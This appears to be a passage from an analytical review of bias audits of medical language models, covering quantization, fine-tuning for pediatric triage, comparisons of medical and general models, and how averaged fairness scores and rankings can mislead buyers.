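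The comparison also depends on how far the researchers compressed the models. On the untuned opioid test, BioMistral is 0.09 ahead of Mistral at 16 bits per parameter, 0.12 ahead at 8 bits, and 0.15 behind at 4 bits. Across both tasks, all eight fairness scores were higher at 8 bits than at 16, and six of the eight were higher at 4 bits than at 16. Adappanavar and colleagues suggest that rounding the parameters disrupts stereotypes the model has learned. Rounding may instead add small errors to every answer. The fairness score counts only statistically significant differences, so these errors could hide a real difference and raise the score.

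### Training a model for one hospital's triage

Aljohani and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B Qwen2.5 on 245 teaching cases and on 117,247 short case summaries from a children's hospital, each paired with the urgency level a nurse had assigned. Qwen without this fine-tuning had written the summaries from the hospital's records. A pediatric emergency physician checked 50 of them, judged 45 faithful to the original notes and found no invented information.

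Fine-tuning cut the model's disagreement with nurses from 51.70% to 25.85%. GPT-4o, which had no such training, disagreed in 56.98% of cases. After training on the task, BERT, a far smaller model from 2018, disagreed in 29.26% of cases, and ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT adapted to medicine, in 30.40%. For this task, training on examples from the hospital evidently mattered more than a model's general ability, and ClinicalBERT's earlier training on clinical notes gave it no visible advantage.

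In the fairness audit, the share of decisions that changed after an added phrase fell from 16.02% to 5.27%. These figures come from the audit's overall table, which conflicts with its other results for some models. But the average of the 39 separate rates on hospital cases fell by a similar proportion, from 19.7% to 6.0%, so the conclusion here doesn't depend on that table. Changes of more than one level, already rare, almost disappeared.

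Comparing phrases in pairs helps show whether either model favors one group. Each phrase has a net figure, which is the percentage of cases in which it lowered the child's urgency minus the percentage in which it raised it. The table gives the first phrase's net figure minus the second's. A positive number means that, on balance, the first phrase lowered urgency more often than the second.

| Phrases compared | Ordinary Qwen | Fine-tuned Qwen |
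|---|---|---|
| Stable housing, unstable housing | 30.7 | 3.7 |
| High-income area, low-income area | 18.2 | 3.4 |
| Speaks English, needs an interpreter | 17.6 | 0.9 |
| Commercial insurance, no insurance | 7.7 | 4.5 |
| White, Black | −0.3 | 1.1 |

The ordinary model treated children in harder circumstances as more urgent, often by a wide margin, despite an instruction in the prompt to ignore those circumstances. Fine-tuning removed most of this difference. Race made almost no difference in either model, and the 1.1 points in the last row amount to four children out of 352.

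The improvement did not extend to phrases describing a busy night or weekend. With these, the fine-tuned model lowered the child's urgency in 10.51% of cases (37), compared with 7.10% (25) for the ordinary model. The difference could be chance, but a crowded department is no reason to consider a child less ill, and Aljohani and colleagues single out this result as a concern.

A model could also have a low rate because it ignores any text after the case summary. Aljohani and colleagues check for this with a test that adds clinical findings, which they call a positive control.

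| Added finding | Ordinary Qwen: urgency raised | Fine-tuned Qwen: urgency raised |
|---|---|---|
| Blue skin, needs help breathing immediately | 94.6% | 100% |
| Having a seizure on arrival | 85.8% | 100% |
| Severe breathing difficulty, low oxygen | 85.8% | 92.6% |
| New confusion | 77.8% | 89.5% |
| Severe pain | 63.9% | 89.8% |
| Likely to need several tests and treatments | 35.8% | 39.5% |

This rules out the explanation that the fine-tuned model ignored the added text and gave every child the same level. The low figures in the last row are mostly appropriate, since the finding doesn't call for a change when a child is already at level 3 or above. However, the finding made the fine-tuned model wrongly lower the child's urgency in 5.1% of cases.

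The test measures whether the model raised the urgency, not whether it assigned the correct level, which is level 1 for a child who needs immediate help breathing. It also uses obvious findings, so a model could respond to all of them and still miss a subtle sign of illness.

The test also does not show that the nurses' levels were fair. Levels from the same hospital served both as training labels and as the standard for accuracy. When physicians reviewed the first 100 test cases, they agreed with the nurse in 74%. The fine-tuned model agrees with the nurses about as often as the physicians did, so any further gain might come from copying the nurses' habits, including biased ones.

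The audit could also miss copied bias. The hospital data that Aljohani and colleagues describe include age, complaint, vital signs and history, but not race or insurance. If the nurses had tended to underrate pain in children with sickle cell disease, most of whom in the US are Black, the model would learn to do the same whenever the record mentioned the disease. Adding the words "Non-Hispanic Black" to a case would not change the model's output, so the model would look fair. To find this kind of bias, researchers need an independent standard, such as the treatment the child turned out to need. Aljohani and colleagues are developing one.

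Two details weaken the comparison with the ordinary model. Aljohani and colleagues tested both models on 245 handbook-style teaching cases as an outside check, and the fine-tuned model's decision stayed the same in about 96% of comparisons. But that model's training set also included 245 handbook-style cases, and if they are the same ones, the check isn't independent. The researchers also chose the fine-tuned model's answer by comparing the probabilities of the five levels, and it isn't clear that they did the same for the ordinary model. If they didn't, the difference in method could account for some of the gain in stability.

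### Why medical training might change a model's bias

The training text is one possible cause. Zhang and colleagues suggest that BioMistral and OpenBioLLM picked up incorrect associations from medical writing, but they didn't examine that writing. Outsiders can't examine OpenBioLLM's training data because its developers haven't disclosed it, according to a list of medical models in *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025). The list also includes MeLLaMA, whose developers trained it on notes from MIMIC-IV. A benchmark built from MIMIC-IV records may therefore test MeLLaMA partly on text from its training data.

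Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, tested the effect of training text more directly. They assembled HC4, an 89-billion-token collection of medical articles, abstracts and guidelines, and took equal amounts of text from two general web collections, SlimPajama and FineWeb. They trained three small models from scratch on each collection, using the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral designs, so differences in results between collections can't come from a base model or from lost safety training.

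For the opioid test, they cut exam questions short after the description of the patient's pain and added "He was prescribed" or "She was prescribed". They compared the probability of nine opioid names with and without the patient's ethnicity, using 72 cases for each group. The score for a group is

net score = number of drugs that became significantly more likely − number that became significantly less likely.

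With the Llama design and medical training text, seven opioids became more likely for Black patients and none became less likely. For white patients, four became more likely and one became less likely. With the GPT-2 design and FineWeb text, eight became less likely for Black patients and seven for white patients, and none became more likely for either. In these examples, the score therefore mostly reflects the effect of mentioning any ethnicity, which is larger than the difference between groups. The score also counts drugs regardless of how much their probabilities changed.

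A model's architecture mattered as well as its training text. A model with the Llama architecture, trained on the same FineWeb text, made six opioids more likely for white patients and none less likely. Results were more consistent for age. For elderly patients, all three models trained on medical text lowered the probability of more opioids than they raised, while for children they raised more than they lowered.

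The experiment shows that training text can change these patterns, but not that medical text makes a model more biased overall. In a separate test of the tone of generated biographies, the models trained on medical text showed no significant shift for either sex. The models are tiny, at 124 to 179 million parameters, and their writing often makes no medical sense. For example, one continued the case of a man with chest pain by prescribing an antibiotic. Maslenkova and colleagues acknowledge that some of these sensitivities might shrink in larger models.

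A different possibility is that medical training weakens safety training. Developers train chat models to refuse prejudiced or harmful requests, and further training on other material can erode that habit. The closest evidence comes from Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025), in *CLINIC*, a benchmark of 13 models in 15 languages. One of its fairness tests asks a model to fill a blank in a medical sentence and counts gender-neutral words such as "they". Another asks the model to choose between patients on social grounds, for instance whether a rich or a poor patient should get the last ventilator, and counts refusals. These are some of the results for widely used languages such as English, Chinese and Spanish:

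| Model | Type | Gender-neutral answers | Refusals to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | general, commercial | 56.5% | 67% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | general, small | 37.3% | 45% |
| MMed-Llama | medical | 33.8% | 37% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | medical | 32.0% | 36% |
| UltraMedical | medical | 28.5% | 36% |
| Qwen 2 1.5B | general, small | 22.3% | 34% |

A small general model scored lower on both of these measures than the medical models, which Ghosh and colleagues report as consistently lowest on fairness. The medical models did score low, but the study didn't test the general models they were built from, so it can't show that medical training lowered their scores.

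The medical models also expressed uncertainty less often and allowed more attempts to bypass their safeguards than most of the general models. This is consistent with a loss of safety training. But a model scores well on these tests mostly by declining to answer, which doesn't show whether it treats two patients equally when it does answer. A model that has become less likely to refuse could still give a man and a woman the same triage level.

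Loss of general ability best explains CLIMB's results. Three of its four adapted models found only 1% to 5% of the recorded diagnoses, while their base models found 27% to 34%. When a model finds so few diagnoses, its bias score depends mainly on a few chance matches and on whether software can parse its answers.

Weak instruction-following can also make a medical model look good. In *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*, Mardian and Liu (2026) added one sentence about equity to medical exam questions and counted how often 47 models brought up race, income or another detail that the question hadn't mentioned. The added sentence raised the average rate from 0.7% to 33.1%. The rate was lowest for the nine medically adapted models, at 19%, compared with 37% for small general models. Mardian and Liu think the effect depends on how well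 a model follows instructions, so the medical models may have scored better because they responded less to the added sentence.

Medical training often increases ability in newer models. In *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, recent medical models mostly outperformed their base models, though the researchers excluded older medical models as severely outdated. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports gains of about 17% for MedGemma 4B and 20% for BioMed-R1 8B over their base models, although the general Qwen3 8B had the highest average of all. The benefit may also depend on model size. In *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026), the 4B MedGemma beat the general Gemma 3 of the same size in most specialties, but the 27B version had no consistent advantage.

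These three studies compare accuracy, not bias, but they suggest that CLIMB's results for medical models are a poor guide to current ones. Aljohani and colleagues measured bias in their pediatric audit, but they tested MedGemma without testing Gemma. Their finding that medical training doesn't guarantee lower bias comes from comparing models from different families. Running Gemma 3 on the same 352 cases would allow a comparison of bias before and after medical training.

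## Why ranking models by one averaged score can mislead

Benchmarks usually give each model one averaged score, which readers then use to rank the models. The ranking can depend heavily on what goes into the average. Among CLIMB's 13 models, LLaMA 2 7B ranks 12th for how evenly it links diagnoses to names, but 2nd for how little its diagnoses change when the patient's gender is changed to female.

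### Averaging over levels of diagnosis

AssocMAD, CLIMB's association score, is an average over five levels of the diagnosis catalogue. Zhang and colleagues report these scores for two small general models (lower is fairer):

| Level | Mistral v0.1 7B | LLaMA 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Chapters | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Blocks | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Categories | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Subcategories | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Full codes | 0.55 | 0.38 |
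| Average | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Mistral has a better average fairness score than LLaMA 3 8B, but LLaMA 3 8B does clearly better on full codes. Ranking all 13 models by full codes alone moves Mistral from 3rd to 6th and LLaMA 3 8B from 5th to 3rd.

The average gives every level the same weight, so about 20 chapters count as much as 94,739 full codes. Opposite biases also cancel most in the chapter scores. Buyers of a tool that suggests billing codes should look at the full-code score, because the tool works with full codes. For a tool that only directs patients to a department, the broad categories are closer to the task.

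Even the order of the averages depends on the choice of names. When Zhang and colleagues used only the most popular name in each group, the two models tied at 0.57.

### Averaging over opposite errors

In the pediatric triage audit by Aljohani and colleagues, adding a personal detail to a case changed 40.75% of GPT-OSS 120B's decisions. The model rated the child as more urgent in 20.41% of comparisons and less urgent in 20.34%. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the mean shift was −0.009 of a triage level, the closest to zero among the nine models in the table.

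GPT-OSS 120B had a mean absolute shift, which ignores direction, of 0.675, the second highest of the nine models. When it changed its decision, it moved the child by about 1.7 levels on average. The paper's fine-tuned Qwen model changed only 5.27% of its decisions, but most of those changes went the same way, so they did not cancel out and its mean shift was 0.027. A ranking by mean shift would put GPT-OSS 120B ahead of the fine-tuned Qwen model.

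These figures come from the audit's overall table, which conflicts with its other results for some models. But opposite changes also nearly cancel out in GPT-OSS 120B's separate results on handbook cases, where phrases about social circumstances lowered urgency in 13.55% of comparisons and raised it in 14.02%.

Opposite errors on different test items can also cancel out in the average. *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) studied this in ten open models, using general stereotypes rather than clinical cases. Each item has a short context followed by either a stereotypical or an anti-stereotypical continuation. The score is 0.5 if the model assigns both continuations the same probability and higher if it assigns more to the stereotypical one. Kumar translated 362 English items into seven languages and compared the averages.

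Every model had a lower average score in every other language than in English. For example, the average was 0.536 in English and 0.506 in Hindi, which makes the models look less biased in Hindi.

A model's average score can move closer to neutral without its preferences getting weaker. Suppose a model scores 0.62 on three items and 0.38 on a fourth, for an average of 0.56. After translation, it scores 0.62 on two items and 0.38 on the other two. The average is now exactly neutral at 0.50, but the model's preference on each item is as strong as before, because each score is still 0.12 away from neutral.

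Kumar's results fit this pattern. The average distance from 0.5 was 0.12 in English and between 0.11 and 0.16 in six of the other languages. It was 0.08 in Hindi, which Kumar attributes to longer sentences diluting the effect of a single word. Scores on individual items were less consistent across languages. A model's score on an English item had a correlation of 0.23 with its score on a translation, compared with 0.48 for a reworded English version.

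Kumar concludes that the average can't distinguish a less biased model from one with different biases. The models do favor these particular stereotypes less in translation, and a strong preference against a stereotype may be less harmful than one for it. The translations may also have changed what some items express. Kumar's conclusion also applies to any signed score in a clinical audit, such as mean shift or change in recall.

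A software mistake can also produce a neutral average. When Kumar deliberately put back labeling errors that are easy to make with these datasets, the English average fell to 0.49, and none of the differences between languages remained statistically reliable.

### Averaging over groups of patients

Young and Matthews found that GPT-4.1-Nano is nearly neutral between women and men overall but tends to disadvantage younger men and older women. Among older patients, decisions that disadvantaged women outnumbered those that disadvantaged men by about 2.4 per 100 pairs. That gap is larger than the 1.7 across all ages for Gemini-3-Flash, which the audit classes as biased against women.

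The result for older patients is unlikely to be chance. If they made up a third of the pairs, the model changed about 290 decisions for them, roughly 184 against women and 109 against men. The result for younger patients is weaker. Under the same assumption, the split would be about 133 to 166, and chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 6% of the time.

GPT-4.1-Nano's direction ratio (changes against women divided by changes against men) also differs by race. It is 0.77 for Asian patients and between 1.11 and 1.27 for the others. Young and Matthews present this as an inversion that the overall figure hides. But if 5% of the pairs were of Asian patients, the ratio for them would be based on only about 57 changed decisions, 25 against women and 32 against men, and chance could easily produce a split that uneven.

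An overall ratio also depends on who is in the sample. With GPT-4.1-Nano, a hospital with mostly older patients would see a bias against women, while a student health clinic might see a slight bias against men, or none.

Two models with similar averages can also differ in their worst category. In HALF, the set of 12 fairness tests by Mekky and colleagues, one dataset has questions about 11 kinds of social stereotype. The 3B and 8B LLaMA models averaged 17.2 and 16.7 points from the fair score of 0. The 3B model's worst category was 23.8 points from 0, while the 8B model's worst, the combination of race and gender, was 39.4 points away. Each category has only 91 questions, so these worst scores are rough.

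### Two rankings of the same 13 models

The next table ranks the models tested in CLIMB by average AssocMAD and by the absolute change in recall when the patient's gender was changed to female. Rank 1 is the fairest.

| Model | AssocMAD | Rank | Change in recall (points) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral v0.2 7B | 0.20 | 1= | 2.74 | 10 |
| Meditron 7B | 0.20 | 1= | 0.54 | 5 |
| Mistral v0.1 7B | 0.29 | 3 | 3.53 | 11 |
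| BioMistral 7B | 0.32 | 4 | 4.30 | 12 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 0.36 | 5 | 1.05 | 7 |
| Mistral v0.3 7B | 0.41 | 6 | 1.24 | 8 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 0.45 | 7 | 0.32 | 1 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 0.49 | 8 | 0.39 | 4 |
| Mistral v0.1 8x7B | 0.54 | 9 | 0.38 | 3 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 0.55 | 10 | 4.90 | 13 |
| Asclepius 7B | 0.67 | 11 | 2.14 | 9 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 0.77 | 12 | 0.36 | 2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 0.97 | 13 | 0.59 | 6 |

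Rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models,

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)).

A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Here the squared differences in rank add up to 470.5, so the correlation is 1 − 2,823 ÷ 2,184, or −0.29. Measuring the change as a percentage of the original recall gives a correlation of −0.25.

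With only 13 models, the true rank correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.3. The two scores could be unrelated, or models with weak associations could tend to change their diagnoses more. Using AssocMAD as a substitute for testing decisions would require a strong positive correlation, which looks unlikely in this group. However, none of the changes in recall was statistically significant, and noise in either score pulls a rank correlation toward zero.

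Three of the medically adapted models, Meditron, Asclepius and OpenBioLLM, could hardly do the diagnosis task. Leaving them out strengthens the correlation to −0.75, which would be significant if the ten remaining models were independent, but they aren't. The four 7B models in the Mistral family have low AssocMAD scores and large changes in recall, while the three LLaMA 2 models have higher scores and small changes. The correlation may therefore mostly reflect a difference between these two families.

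Some ranks are also fragile. LLaMA 2 7B is 5th on AssocMAD when the score uses the two most popular names in each group, but adding a third name puts it last.

### One model on two benchmarks

A model can also rank well on one test of changed decisions and badly on another. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 US medical licensing questions. They asked each question as written and then with six opening phrases, each describing a man or a woman who was white, Black or Hispanic. The 27B MedGemma had the lowest rate of changed answers (16.0%) and the highest accuracy (87.1%).

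In the pediatric triage audit, the 27B MedGemma models were among the least stable. The text-only version's results may come from a fault in the test, but the other version changed about 40% of its decisions on hospital cases and about 30% on handbook cases.

The tasks differ in ways that could explain this. An exam question has one correct answer, and a model that can answer it correctly is unlikely to switch to another. Triage often involves a close choice between neighboring levels, so a small influence can change the result. The exam test also put the patient's identity at the start of the case, while the triage audit added a phrase at the end. A hospital buying a triage tool would learn more from the triage result.

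In the exam test, the opening phrase often gave the patient's age as 45, regardless of the patient described in the rest of the question. One version introduced the patient as a white man of 45 and then, in the same sentence, as a woman of 25. Some answers may have changed because the case contradicted itself. The medical models also ran at temperature 0.7, so their answers could vary between runs of the same question, and Deb Purkayastha and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

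The six models' rates average 36.0%, but the reported rate over all comparisons is 20.3%. The two should match because every model answered the same number of questions. Each model's rate corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 150, so the rates may count questions in which at least one version changed the answer. In that case, OpenBioLLM's rate should be above 60%, because some versions reportedly changed more than 60% of its answers, but the table gives 59.3%.

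The study also used GPT-4o-mini to check the models' explanations for stereotypes. This produced a different ranking:

| Model | Answers changed | Stereotype flags per question |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 16.0% | 3.68 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 30.0% | 1.81 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30.7% | 3.55 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 31.3% | 3.98 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 48.7% | 5.09 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 59.3% | 2.75 |

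MedGemma has the third-highest rate of flags, while OpenBioLLM, the least stable model, has the second-lowest. The flags are weak evidence because no clinician checked them. On one question, MedGemma changed its diagnosis to a brain tumor for a white man and for a Black woman. GPT-4o-mini flagged the first change as a possible stereotype about white men and the second as a possible stereotype about Black women. The changed diagnosis may have triggered these flags more than any prejudice in the explanation did.

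Deb Purkayastha and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy, stability and stereotypes separately. Averaging stability and stereotype scores would make little sense here, because stability is fairly objective while the stereotype score depends on another model's ratings.

### The case for a single score

Mekky and colleagues argue that buyers need a combined score that reflects how much harm a biased answer could do. A biased medical decision is more likely to injure someone than a biased news summary. They sort the uses of language models by how reversible the harm is, how vulnerable the affected people are and how quickly the harm follows.

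Medicine, law, hiring and mental health get a weight of 3. Education, recommendations and translation get 2, and news summaries and general chatbots get 1. If w is a dataset's weight and s is the model's fairness score on it, from 0 to 1, then

HALF = 100 × (sum of w × s) ÷ (sum of w).

There is a good argument for using a single weighted score. People who must choose one model will combine the results somehow, and published weights at least let others see and dispute how they did it. Reporting many separate scores also lets a vendor advertise only the best one. Mekky and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are value judgments and invite users to set their own.

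They also report that weighting by harm changes the ranking substantially. GPT-4.1, for instance, is second in their unweighted column but fifth in the weighted one. But in all eight rows, the unweighted column matches the model's score on one dataset, the questions about social stereotypes, rather than its average across the 12 datasets. Claude 4 scores 0.76 on those questions and 76.33 in the unweighted column, while the plain average of its 12 scores is 60.9.

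| Model | Published "unweighted" score | Actual plain average | HALF (weighted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 76.3 | 60.9 | 60.7 |
| o4-mini | 54.6 | 55.5 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 54.6 | 56.6 | 57.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 56.8 | 52.7 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.3 | 48.6 | 47.6 |
| LLaMA 3B | 36.9 | 45.8 | 44.2 |
| LLaMA 1B | 22.9 | 42.5 | 43.3 |
| LLaMA 8B | 38.2 | 42.7 | 41.6 |

With the correct averages, GPT-4.1 ranks fifth under either set of weights. Changing the weights only swaps o4-mini with GPT-4.1-mini, and LLaMA 1B with LLaMA 8B, which are nearly tied. The choice of weights still determines which model ranks second, but it matters much less than the paper suggests.

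For a hospital, HALF's choice of datasets is a bigger problem than its weights. Only one of the 12 datasets changes a patient's identity in a medical question, and it supplies 3 of the 27 units of weight, so about 89% of the score comes from other tests.

### Scores that depend on the other models tested

HALF's datasets use different units, such as accuracy and the share of hiring decisions that change. Mekky and colleagues put them on one scale by comparing each model with the others in the test. For a measure on which lower is better,

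z = (model's result − average over all models) ÷ (standard deviation over all models)

s = 1 ÷ (1 + eᶻ).

A model with an average result always gets a HALF score of 0.5. If every model became twice as biased, the average and the standard deviation would also double, so all the scores would stay the same. The scores can therefore show that one model is fairer than another, but not that either is fair enough to use.

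A model's score can also change when someone adds another model to the comparison or removes one. One dataset measures how far accuracy falls when questions contain a misleading hint. GPT-4.1 lost 6.1 points on average and scored 0.48. DeepSeek V3 lost 14.4 points, by far the most, which raised both the average loss across models and the standard deviation. Without DeepSeek V3, GPT-4.1 would score 0.24 with the same answers.

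Removing one model from the comparison can change how the others rank. Recalculating the published results without LLaMA 3B puts GPT-4.1-mini ahead of o4-mini by about a point or less. The main reason is the education dataset, where LLaMA 3B was the fairest model by a wide margin. Without it, GPT-4.1-mini's score on that dataset rises from 0.67 to 0.79, while o4-mini's barely changes. A buyer choosing between those two models would therefore get a different recommendation depending on whether the researchers had also tested LLaMA 3B.

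The scaling can also enlarge trivial differences. On the 308 medical questions with changed identities, accuracy differed from accuracy on the neutral versions by an average of 1.50 points for GPT-4.1 and 1.12 points for GPT-4.1-mini. The 0.38-point gap between the models is about one question out of 308, but scaling turns it into scores of 0.36 and 0.64. This makes a difference of 3.1 points in the final HALF score, more than the gap between first and third place.

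In 10 of the 11 comparisons, GPT-4.1 was also more accurate than it was on the neutral version, but the score counts these gains as unfairness.

Errors are hard to see in a combined score. In one of HALF's datasets, models complete sentences about groups of people, and the formula gives less positive text a higher score, even though more positive text counts as better in the paper's results table. So LLaMA 8B, which wrote the least positive text of the eight models, has the highest score on that dataset. Readers could not detect this from the model's final score of 41.6.

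### Reporting a profile instead

A better report would give several results for each model on the task the buyer has in mind. It needs the model's accuracy, the size and direction of any bias with a margin of error, the groups that the bias affects most, and the instability floor. For three of the models in EQUITRIAGE, such a profile could look like this:

| | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-4.1-Nano |
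|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with nurses (weighted kappa) | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Net disadvantage to women, per 100 pairs (95% interval) | 4.4 (3.7 to 5.1) | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.4) | 0.5 (−0.1 to 1.2) |
| A group with a stronger bias (direction ratio) | chest pain (9.1) | chest pain (4.8) | aged 65 and over (1.7) |
| Decisions changed between apparently identical texts | 11.9% | 0.5% | 4.8% |

The intervals are approximate and based on the number of decisions that changed in each direction. The last row comes from the prompt that removed the patient's name, age and gender, so it is only a substitute for a floor measured with the standard prompt.

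DeepSeek is worse than Gemini in every row. Choosing between Gemini and GPT-4.1-Nano is harder, because Gemini agrees with nurses more often and gives more consistent answers but has a larger overall bias against women and a marked one for chest pain. A hospital with a separate protocol for chest pain might reasonably choose Gemini, but an average of the four rows would not show the reason for that choice.

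Researchers should rank two models only when the difference between them is larger than its margin of error. The simplest check is whether their intervals overlap. DeepSeek's and Gemini's intervals don't overlap, so the report can rank Gemini higher on this measure. In the exam test, MedGemma's rate of 16.0% (interval about 10% to 22%) is clearly separate from the next-lowest rate (interval about 23% to 37%). But the models in second, third and fourth place changed 45, 46 and 47 answers out of 150, so the report should show them as tied.

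Two models can differ even when their intervals overlap. The intervals for Gemini and GPT-4.1-Nano overlap slightly, but the difference between the models is 1.2 decisions per 100 pairs. If their errors are independent, the interval for that difference is roughly 0.3 to 2.1, which excludes zero. Because both models judged the same patients, calculating the interval for the difference directly from the paired results is more accurate than comparing two separate intervals.

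Chance alone can make one group look worse off than the others. If a researcher tests ten groups of equal size and there is no true difference between them, the worst result will still typically be about one and a half standard errors worse than the average. The report should therefore say how many groups the researchers examined and how many cases each one contained. It is best to name the groups of most concern before the test and confirm any surprising result on new cases.

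Kumar also recommends rewording the test cases without changing their meaning, then measuring how far the average moves and checking whether each item keeps its score. These checks would suit clinical audits too. If a model disadvantages women in one set of chest-pain cases and men in a reworded set, the bias probably depends on the wording.

A hospital can use a model's profile without averaging the scores by setting a minimum accuracy and a maximum bias for each important group, and rejecting any model that fails either. A good result for patients with sprained ankles then can't make up for undertriage of women with chest pain, as it could in a weighted score. The hospital still has to choose the limits, but it can express them in units that clinicians can discuss, such as the number of patients in 100 who would wait longer.
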